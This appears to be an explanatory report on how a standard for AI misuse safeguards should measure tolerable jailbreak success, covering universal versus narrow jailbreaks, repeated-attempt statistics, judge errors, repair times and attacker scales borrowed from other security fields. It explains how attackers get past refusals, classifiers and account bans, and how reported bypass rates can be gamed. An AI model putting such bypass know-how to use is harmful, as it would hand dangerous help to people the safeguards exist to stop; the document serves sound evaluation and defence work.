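# How much jailbreak success an AI misuse safeguard standard should tolerate, and against which attackers

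## What is a safeguard bypass, and why is some rate of it expected?

The most capable AI models, called frontier models, can write software, explain laboratory procedures and find security flaws in computer systems. Most of that is useful, but some of it could also help a person make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. Developers therefore add misuse safeguards, which are measures to keep users from getting dangerous help. Users can sometimes get that help anyway by wording a request in the right way, which is called a jailbreak. Developers and the British government institute that tests their models both expect some jailbreaks to work, so a standard for safeguards has to state how much failure is acceptable, how to count it, and what sort of attacker the safeguards should withstand.

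### What developers withhold, and how

Companies put their heaviest safeguards only on some models. The large developers have published safety policies that name the severe risks they worry about and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra scrutiny or protection. A company tests its models against these thresholds and adds safeguards when a model has reached one and could enable serious harm without them. The Frontier Model Forum describes this process in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and every member's policy lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

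In some fields, the line between requests to allow and requests to block is fairly easy to draw. Anthropic wants its Claude models to help with college chemistry homework and to refuse help with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the chemical weapons treaty controls most tightly. Computer security is harder, because attackers and defenders do much the same things. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. It blocks work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware and sabotage of water or power systems. It intends to allow debugging, patching and other upkeep. A category between these covers penetration testing (staged attacks on a client's own systems to find weak points) and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Security professionals do both every day, and they differ from criminals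 in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed. Anthropic blocks this category until it has better ways to recognise trustworthy users. It also blocks a large share of a milder category, which includes searches for flaws that other available models can find too, although it does not consider those requests very worrying.

Developers can use several layers of safeguards to withhold dangerous help. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, groups them into three kinds in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop a person who has access from drawing out harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep attackers away from the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a plausible full set for a hypothetical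 developer. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. The next layer is classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen the conversation. One rejects harmful requests as they arrive, and another checks each answer alongside the request and blocks it if it is dangerous. Both log the incident, and the developer uses the logs to monitor accounts. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in grave cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for that person to open another account. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates its models every 24 hours with the ones it has learned about.

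Under restricted access, only chosen users can use a model's full abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is for a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Nearly all of these layers depend on the developer running the model on machines it controls. If a company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), users can run it themselves without the classifiers. They can also cheaply remove the refusal training, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, and the developer cannot patch their copies. A limit on bypasses therefore applies mainly to models that people use through a company's own service.

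### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour or very few, while a universal jailbreak is reusable and unblocks most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps, so an attacker who gets only one answer has made little progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), whose team at the AI Security Institute attacks models to test them, likened a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful, accurate information, and contrasted this with a model producing one toxic remark.

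Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in 2025, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In a safeguards report from the same year, Anthropic was concerned with techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain. Clymer and colleagues set the strictest criterion, under which the technique must work on any question and the response must match what a model without safeguards would give. Someone who got full answers to seven questions out of ten would have a universal jailbreak under Anthropic's majority wording, but not under the other two criteria. A claim that testers found "no universal jailbreak" is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the cut-off.

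Anthropic considers narrow jailbreaks usually low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. But under its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, raters can raise the score of a narrow or unreliable technique if it has produced something grave, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

### Uplift and the baseline

How bad a bypass is also depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Uplift is the amount by which the model's help raises an attacker's chance of causing harm, and the baseline is the set of tools and models the attacker already has. The AI Security Institute asked people without expertise to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for the baseline group, which had only the internet. The measured uplift would probably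 have been smaller if the baseline group had used an older AI model.

Baselines also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, Anthropic would rate it as serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to the flaw today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

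The choice of baseline is contentious because the tools attackers already have include other companies' models. When FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke the safeguards of two for under $300 each. If the baseline includes weakly defended models, each one lowers the measured uplift from bypasses of every other model, and a developer can cite a careless rival as a reason to relax its own safeguards. If the baseline excludes them, a standard may require burdensome safeguards against giving help that anyone can get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the baseline as an open question and suggests that companies might benefit from agreeing on a common practice.

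### Why developers do not expect perfect resistance

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that it expected many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5 and some narrow harmful ones. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Some bypasses are expected partly because developers train models both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and safety training may not cover every way of framing a request. Models' responses also vary. According to Microsoft guidance that Kumari summarised in *Explained* in November 2026, a prompt that fails once may produce a different result when the user changes or repeats it.

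Attackers also adapt. Davies said that over two years his team had responded to each improvement in defences with more sophisticated attacks, and that the field was "a long way from cracking it" where dedicated adversaries are concerned. More people also look for weaknesses once a model is on sale, as Clymer and colleagues point out, so safeguards that held during testing may fail afterwards.

Some recent results look better. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's automated attacks, and Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 at the end of June 2026. A failed search is valuable evidence that a jailbreak is hard to find, but it cannot establish that none exists. In the trial with the ten forbidden questions, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. *Next-generation Constitutional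 Classifiers* (January 2026) reports that a bug bounty challenge, in which Anthropic invited people to break the classifiers, did find one.

Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Realistically, then, new jailbreaks will keep appearing as old ones are fixed. The bypass that remains at any given time, with every safeguard in place, is called the residual bypass. Testers can express it as a per-attempt bypass rate, the share of single attempts that get through, or as a campaign bypass probability, the chance that one attacker gets the withheld help before giving up or being stopped.

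Developers can lower the rate of bypasses that remains, and Davies attributes most of the progress so far to deliberate investment and little of it to models becoming more intelligent. But lowering the rate can also mean refusing more harmless requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that only those that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band of needless refusals the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also makes some jailbreaks minor, because they unblock only requests inside the margin that were unlikely to do harm anyway. However, it can disrupt legitimate work. When Anthropic trained a new classifier in June 2026 to close one reported bypass, it accepted more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.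 Better engineering can reduce these drawbacks. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas the next generation adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Even with a better classifier, though, moving the boundary to catch more harmful requests will catch more harmless ones as well.

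### What a usable limit has to contain

The AI Security Institute advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, and preferably which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute asks which metrics to use and what threshold to set on them for a given level of risk. A usable limit therefore specifies what testers count, which attacker they assume, and what level the rule allows.

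A rule that reads "at most 1% of jailbreaks succeed" sets a level without defining what is measured. A jailbreak is successful by definition, so the drafter presumably meant jailbreak attempts, but the rule doesn't specify which attempts count. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 prompts from public forums, most of which stopped working months ago, and five get through. The developer reports 0.5% and claims to comply. An outside tester then hires specialists to write 1,000 fresh prompts for the same model, and 200 get through, a rate of 20%. Both counted correctly, and the rule gives an inspector no basis for preferring one figure to the other. The two might also define success differently, since one could count any reply that touches on the forbidden subject while the other counts only complete and accurate instructions.

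Published figures for safeguard bypass are hard to compare. Anthropic described its first classifiers by the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded, 4.4%, and the next generation by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities its testers found per thousand queries, 0.005. These figures measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the improvement. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI criticizes developers for describing safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not whether it is secure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests on AI models, does state the unit beside the score. For help with chemical or biological weapons, it reports the "chance of a break within one attempt", which is not the chance of success for someone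 who keeps trying all week.

The 1% rule also doesn't specify an attacker. The same safeguards may stop a curious novice almost every time but delay a well-funded team by only a few hours, and a single percentage cannot describe both. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the attacker they are worried about as a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

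Testing cannot determine what bypass rate a standard should tolerate. That depends on how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits, which the Frontier Model Forum says requires public discussion. A drafter who writes "1%" into a standard has made that choice without giving a reason for it.

A rule with all three parts might say that a person with no training in biology and less than $30,000, working for a month, must have no more than one chance in a hundred of getting detailed answers to most of a fixed list of dangerous questions. People could dispute every number in this rule, but they could also test it by recruiting such novices, giving them a month and counting how many succeed. The test would be expensive, because even if every recruit failed, about 300 of them would have to try before a tester could claim with 95% confidence that the true chance was below 1%. Clymer and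 colleagues suggest a cheaper method. Their hypothetical developer employs a red team, people whose job is to break the safeguards, who are on average more competent than the novices. The developer records how long each of them takes to get the dangerous requests answered, and treats those times as a cautious estimate of the effort a novice would need.

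## What should a limit on bypasses measure?

A standard could set a threshold for any of six measures: the per-attempt bypass rate, the campaign bypass probability, whether testers find a universal jailbreak within a fixed effort, the money or expert time needed to find one, how harmful the unblocked help is, and how long the developer takes to detect and close the jailbreak. The campaign probability is the most relevant, because harm depends on whether a determined person eventually gets the help the safeguard is meant to withhold. But it is expensive to measure, so a workable standard would probably combine it with a less expensive estimate of the effort attackers need and a limit on repair time. A developer could meet the threshold for any one measure without making misuse less likely.

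### Repeated attempts

Per-attempt bypass rates are easy to collect, and repeating the same test after every update quickly shows whether a change has weakened the safeguards. But a blocked user can usually try again, so a low rate per attempt can add up to a high chance of eventual success.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

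1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting through the safeguards, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). To keep that chance down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the per-attempt success rate to about 0.001%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how repeating requests affects Llama 2, a small model that Meta released in 2023. They sent it 50 harmful requests in plain wording, and it refused them all. When they sent each request 100 times, an automated judge found at least one useful harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. The study covers only small open models, so its percentages are weak evidence about commercial products.

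The formula applies to one request with a fixed chance of success, but testers usually report an average over many requests. An average of 0.1% could mean that every request has a 0.1% chance on each try, so an attacker who repeats any one of them 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It could also mean that one request in a thousand always gets an answer and the others never do, so repetition doesn't help the attacker. Real models fall somewhere between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially for any single request as attempts increase. Averaged over many requests, that chance can shrink far more slowly, because some requests have a tiny chance of success on each try.

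Two models with the same average success rate per attempt can differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker who keeps trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers. The average chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Under a cap on the per-attempt rate, nearly all of these settings would have looked equally safe.

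A developer can also lower its reported rate without stopping any attacker. It could fill the test with stale prompts from public forums, train its classifiers on the test's own prompts, or report only one version of each attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the share of requests that at least one version of an attack unblocks. If three versions each succeed on a different tenth of the requests, each scores 10%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 30% of them. Harm can also come from a series of requests that each look harmless, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues showed in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), so a cap on bypasses per request misses it.

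### Why attempts are not independent

The 63% figure is only a reference point, because real attempts affect one another. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak can share it or reuse it, and with reuse, later attempts may succeed almost every time instead of once in a thousand. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no harmful intent may also find and publish jailbreaks that novices then use. A novice who copies one skips the search.

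Failures cluster too, since someone without a good idea can fail a thousand times in much the same way. In one set of contest figures from Gray Swan, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model's safeguards, but only 1,179 of 4,508 participants, about 26%, succeeded even once. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. If each had made that many independent attempts with a 2.8% chance of success, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once.

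Account bans reduce the number of attempts a user can make. At a per-attempt success rate of 0.1%, a user banned after 20 attempts has had about a 2% chance of success. If the user can open two more accounts and make 20 attempts on each, the chance rises to about 6%. How much bans help therefore depends on how well identity checks keep banned users from returning, which a per-attempt rate doesn't measure.

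### Measuring whole campaigns

A month-long test with a few hundred novices measures the campaign bypass probability directly, and it captures these effects as long as the testers leave bans and updates switched on.

The cheaper design from Clymer and colleagues also gives more detail. Each red team member's results form a curve relating the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests answered. Graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Constant bans would interrupt the testers and make the results erratic, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their recorded time. A separate team works out how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods the team cannot use.

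The probability that one campaign succeeds doesn't account for the number of campaigns. If 100 attackers work independently and each has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If one attacker shares a jailbreak, the others become more likely to succeed.

The standard has to set the terms of the test. A developer that set them could meet the cap without improving its safeguards by defining a campaign as one afternoon, recruiting testers who give up easily, treating the first ban as the end of the attempt, or forbidding testers to use jailbreaks that circulate online.

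### Why success rates from different tests are hard to compare

Most published figures are attack success rates. Such a rate is usually the share of harmful requests that an attack unblocked, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Whether a request counts as unblocked depends on the rule the testers chose for combining several tries. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if both tests estimate the same quantity and both measure it accurately.

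Published comparisons often give attacks unequal numbers of tries. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The testers generated 392 answers to each request for the new attack and picked the most promising, but generated only one for the established attack. A request with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that the new attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its sampling set to be very random, and reached 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model, though with a somewhat different judge.

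The number of tries can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on one model. When the first had up to 25 tries at each request and the second had one, their success rates were 64% and 32%. When each had up to five tries, the rates were 16% and 66%. The first attack also had fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

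Tests also differ in how they decide that an attempt has succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with several automated judges. One attack ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when the judge accepted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, but last, at 2.7%, when the judge was a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. They read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request. Testers may also disagree about partial successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts them as successes, but another tester could reasonably count them as failures.

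Judges also make mistakes, and their mistakes can make equally safe systems look different. If the true success rate is α, and a judge recognises a share T of real successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures, the rate it reports will on average be:

T × α + F × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true jailbreak success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. For instance, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes produces the 60%.

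For strong safeguards, failed attempts miscounted as bypasses matter most, because nearly every attempt fails. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's tests, compared its automated judge with human labels for 600 answers. The judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. With those error rates, it would report a bypass rate of about 2.4% for safeguards whose true rate was 0.1%, and nearly all the bypasses it reported would be mistakes. A standard that sets a very low cap therefore needs people to check the reported bypasses. They should also check a sample of the reported failures, since missed jailbreaks make a developer look safer than it is.

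The test requests can also be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The paper that introduced the set had reported success rates above 80% in this category and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

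MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, adds that different organisations test with different attack sets that they never spell out. This makes it hard to reproduce results or justify claims of coverage to auditors and regulators. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around a success rate but corrects none of these problems. A cap on success rates can therefore work only within a single test, for which the standard fixes the requests, attacks, number of tries, model settings and judge. Developers could train against a test they know in full, so whoever runs it would have to keep the requests private and replace them regularly.

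### Finding a universal jailbreak, and what it costs

A standard could measure whether testers can find any universal jailbreak in a set number of hours, instead of measuring a success rate. If they find one, the result is hard to dispute because an inspector can try the jailbreak. The test also focuses on bypasses that help with many steps of a harmful project.

Whether a test finds a jailbreak depends heavily on its size. Suppose experts need 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak in a model, with the same chance of success in every hour. A test of 40 expert hours would miss it about two times in three, and the developer would pass. A test of 400 hours would miss it about one time in fifty. The type of attack matters too. Timm and colleagues used only static attacks, whose content does not change in response to the model's answers. They left out adaptive attacks, which they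 consider particularly effective against the most robust models. Because new jailbreaks appear after a test, the AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly.

The cut-off for "universal" gives a developer an easy way to pass. If a jailbreak counts only when it gets answers to all ten questions on a list, the developer can make one question almost impossible to unblock and leave the other nine as they were. Timm and colleagues set the cut-off at 75% of the requests in a domain, so a developer would have to do the same for a little over a quarter of them. An attacker who needs the remaining answers could still get them. Passing also doesn't show that the safeguard stops narrow jailbreaks, even one that unblocks something very harmful.

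Reporting the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak gives more information than a pass or a fail. A drafter can compare the hours and dollars a jailbreak takes with what a particular attacker could spend. The AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference between models in the effort needed to jailbreak them for certain malicious requests. Computer Weekly reported that the institute's testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models and several hours in later ones.

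These figures are the cost of finding a jailbreak, which may be far higher than the cost of using one. If a team spends $50,000 finding a jailbreak and then posts it online, the next user pays nothing. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore watches black markets and buys any jailbreak priced below what a novice might conceivably pay.

Cost estimates also depend on the testers. Timm and colleagues caution that their dollar figures assume an attacker who already has their tools, so the figures can rank models but do not give an absolute price. On the models they broke, attacks put together by an expert yielded roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random combinations did. A developer could therefore inflate its estimate without making its safeguards harder to break, either by hiring inexperienced testers, who take longer, or by paying high fees, which raises the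 cost in dollars.

An average can also hide the attackers who succeed quickly. Suppose half the testers break one model within an hour and the other half have still failed when the test ends at 100 hours. If the developer records 100 hours for each tester who failed, the average is about 50 hours. A model that every tester breaks after 50 hours has almost the same average, although it would stop anyone with only a day. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) avoids this by using survival curves, a method from medical statistics. For each number of attack strategies tried, the curve gives the probability that no jailbreak has been found yet. A standard could use the same method with hours, for example by requiring that no more than one tester in twenty succeeds within 40 hours.

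### Severity

A simple success rate counts a bypass that produces a textbook summary the same as one that produces a working attack. A standard could instead cap severity, by requiring developers to fix any jailbreak above a certain grade. For example, the factors in Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks include how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it unblocks, how easily they can turn it into a working attack and how easy it is to find.

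Raters can grade only the jailbreaks that somebody has found, so a cap on severity does not limit how many others exist or how often they work. Testers may also lack the evidence to grade severity. Timm and colleagues, for example, checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much uplift they gave.

A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to conclude that the same help was available elsewhere, because that lowers the grade without changing what the model does. It could also grade several jailbreaks individually as minor when an attacker could combine them into something serious. Anthropic's draft lets raters raise the grade in that case, but they have to notice the combination.

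### Time to detect and close a bypass

Limits on repair time make sense because everyone in the field expects new jailbreaks, and faster repairs give attackers less time to use each one. The limit should depend on how fast an attacker can do harm. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that allows itself one month to correct a dangerous deployment, a figure they call arbitrary. In their simulation, which used example numbers, the risk passed the developer's risk threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such cases as an open problem.

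A limit on the time per bypass also doesn't account for the number of bypasses. A developer that has twelve bypasses a year and closes each in three days leaves its model vulnerable for 36 days if they don't overlap, which is longer than if it had a single bypass and took 30 days to close it.

Such a limit is easiest to meet if the clock starts when the developer learns of the bypass. A developer that hardly looked for jailbreaks could then promptly fix the few it found, while attackers used the others for months. A better rule would count from the first known use, which the developer can often trace in stored conversations once it knows what to look for. Developers can also block a jailbreak's exact wording while the underlying technique still works. Timm and colleagues expect companies to do this with widely circulated prompts, so they adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them.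 A standard should therefore count a bypass as closed only when testers have written new variants of it and those fail too.

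## How can a standard describe attackers, from novices to state programmes?

A standard can describe attackers by their skill in the field they want to misuse, their skill at jailbreaking, their money, their time and the number of attempts they can make. No established scale covers all five. Specialists in other kinds of security rank attackers by their general resources or rate the attacks themselves, while AI developers mostly give brief descriptions of the attackers they worry about.

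### Attacker scales in other fields

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a scale for classifying attackers who try to steal model weights. The scale's five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, rank operations by the people, time and money behind them.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
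| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
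| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure developed over decades | The few operations that leading states prioritise most |

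The levels describe operations, so one country's operations can fall at several levels. Each level includes the capabilities of the levels below it. This makes the scale easy to use, but it requires ranking very different attackers in a single order. OC3 covers both a ten-person criminal gang and a disgruntled employee. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only partly.

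IEC 62443, the international standard for securing the control systems of factories and power stations, describes four security levels in words. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation. Level 4 protects against attackers with the same means and skills but extensive resources and high motivation.

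Motivation matters for AI safeguards because it affects how soon an attacker gives up, and RAND's levels reflect it only indirectly, through time and budget. But IEC 62443 attaches no sums of money to words such as "moderate", so two inspectors could place the same attacker at different levels. IEC 62443 also separates the level a plant needs from the level its defences have reached, and an AI standard could do the same. For example, a developer might need to withstand determined novices, but its latest test might show that it withstands only casual ones.

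Evaluators who certify the security of computer products rate attacks instead of attackers. Under the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which supports an international certification scheme, they add up points for five factors to get a total called the attack potential.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month, then rising to 19 for more than six months |
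| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several different fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical information |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several kinds of bespoke equipment |

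An attack that scores 0 to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The developer claims resistance up to one of these levels, and the product fails if evaluators find a successful attack at or below that level. For example, a product that claims resistance to High attacks fails if an attack that scores 21 points succeeds.

Suppose an expert with public information and an ordinary account finds a jailbreak in three weeks. The time adds 4 points and the expertise adds 6. If the developer doesn't monitor accounts, access is unlimited and adds nothing, so the total is 10, or Enhanced-Basic. If the developer bans suspicious users, evaluators might rate three weeks of access as moderate, which adds 4 points. The attack is then rated Moderate, so the developer gets credit for its monitoring. However, the basic model leaves out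 attacks that rely on unlikely chance events, and many jailbreaks work partly by chance.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead describes the attacker that a nuclear plant must defeat, which it calls the design basis threat. Its regulations have included such a description since 1979 and require plants to defend against the threat "with high assurance". The rule in the online federal code (eCFR) describes well-trained, dedicated attackers, some with military skills, who are willing to kill or die and know enough to find the equipment they need to attack. They may come in one group or several, through one entrance or many, and may have help from inside the plant.

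The duty also has an upper limit. Section 50.13 of the federal nuclear regulations excuses plant owners from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The limit can also depend on the kind of attack. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, an update covered attacks by land, by water and over the internet but not from the air.

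A description like this can go out of date. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in the 1990s the description covered three attackers and one insider who only passed on information. It had barely changed since the 1970s, when the conventional wisdom was that intelligence agencies would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. On September 11, 2001, 19 hijackers carried out attacks that the agencies had failed to stop. A standard for AI safeguards would need more frequent reviews, because the tools available to a novice change every few months.

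### How AI developers describe the attacker

AI developers' definitions are looser. When the Frontier Model Forum reviewed its members' cyber policies in February 2026, it found that nearly all the thresholds concerned help that narrows the gap between people with limited training and specialists. Amazon's threshold, among the more specific, covered a model that helps a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks that use them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind described the attacks a model might enable without naming an attacker. Meta described outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network.

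The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives examples at both ends of the scale for chemical and biological weapons: people with low or moderate skill who make known chemical weapons, and highly skilled people who develop new biological ones. The policies generally did not discuss highly skilled and well-resourced groups, which the Forum thought might be able to do the greatest harm.

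These definitions all describe who would benefit from a model's help, but not who could get past its safeguards. A developer therefore can't tell from its own threshold whether to test the safeguards with novices or professional jailbreakers.

### Uplift to a novice and uplift to an expert

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. A state or a trained expert already has many of the rungs, in the form of knowledge, money, staff and materials. A model adds some of the missing rungs but not all of them, since explaining uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges.

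For a novice, uplift means a chance of doing something they could not do before. So far, the measured effects are larger on written tasks than in laboratory work. When the AI Security Institute asked novices to write virus-recovery protocols, they did much better with frontier models than with the internet alone. But in a 153-person laboratory trial described by CSIS, models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Newer models may help more, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

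For an expert, uplift usually means that a difficult step becomes faster or possible. CSIS cites researchers who used specialised AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so the models were most useful to people who already had considerable expertise and resources.

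The two kinds of uplift are hard to compare because a larger proportional increase can be a smaller absolute one. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of causing a disaster from 0.01% to 0.1%, and an expert's from 10% to 15%. The novice's chance grows tenfold, which is an increase of 0.09 percentage points. The expert's grows by only half, but that is an increase of 5 percentage points. Which matters more depends on the number of people in each group. With ten experts and 100 novices, the model adds 0.5 expected disasters through the experts and 0.09 through the novices. With 10,000 novices, it adds 9 through the novices. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to weigh uplift spread across many novices against uplift to one capable attacker. A standard that covers only the novice tier implies an answer, which should be justified with an estimate of the number of attackers in each tier.

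A novice needs help at almost every step, including troubleshooting, and so probably needs a universal jailbreak. An expert who is missing one step needs only one answer, which a narrow jailbreak could provide. A standard that rules out only universal jailbreaks therefore protects mainly against novices.

### Skill in the field and skill at jailbreaking

An attacker has to get past the safeguards and then use the answers, and these tasks take different skills. A biologist may be poor at prompting and give up after a few refusals. A professional jailbreaker may get a full set of answers but not know whether they are correct or how to use them in a laboratory.

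Subject expertise can sometimes make up for a lack of jailbreaking skill, and vice versa. A biologist can split a dangerous question into narrow technical ones that look like ordinary research, and can spot a wrong answer. A skilled jailbreaker can ask the model to explain its answers, but this helps only as far as the model is accurate. The two skills overlap more in computer security than in biology, because many people who probe AI safeguards have a background in hacking and models can now carry out much of a cyberattack themselves.

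Common Criteria evaluators make a similar distinction. They score general expertise separately from knowledge of the particular product, and use the "multiple experts" level only when an attack needs expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Jailbreaking a model to get help with a pathogen fits this description. Several people with moderate skill in the same field still count as proficient, not as experts.

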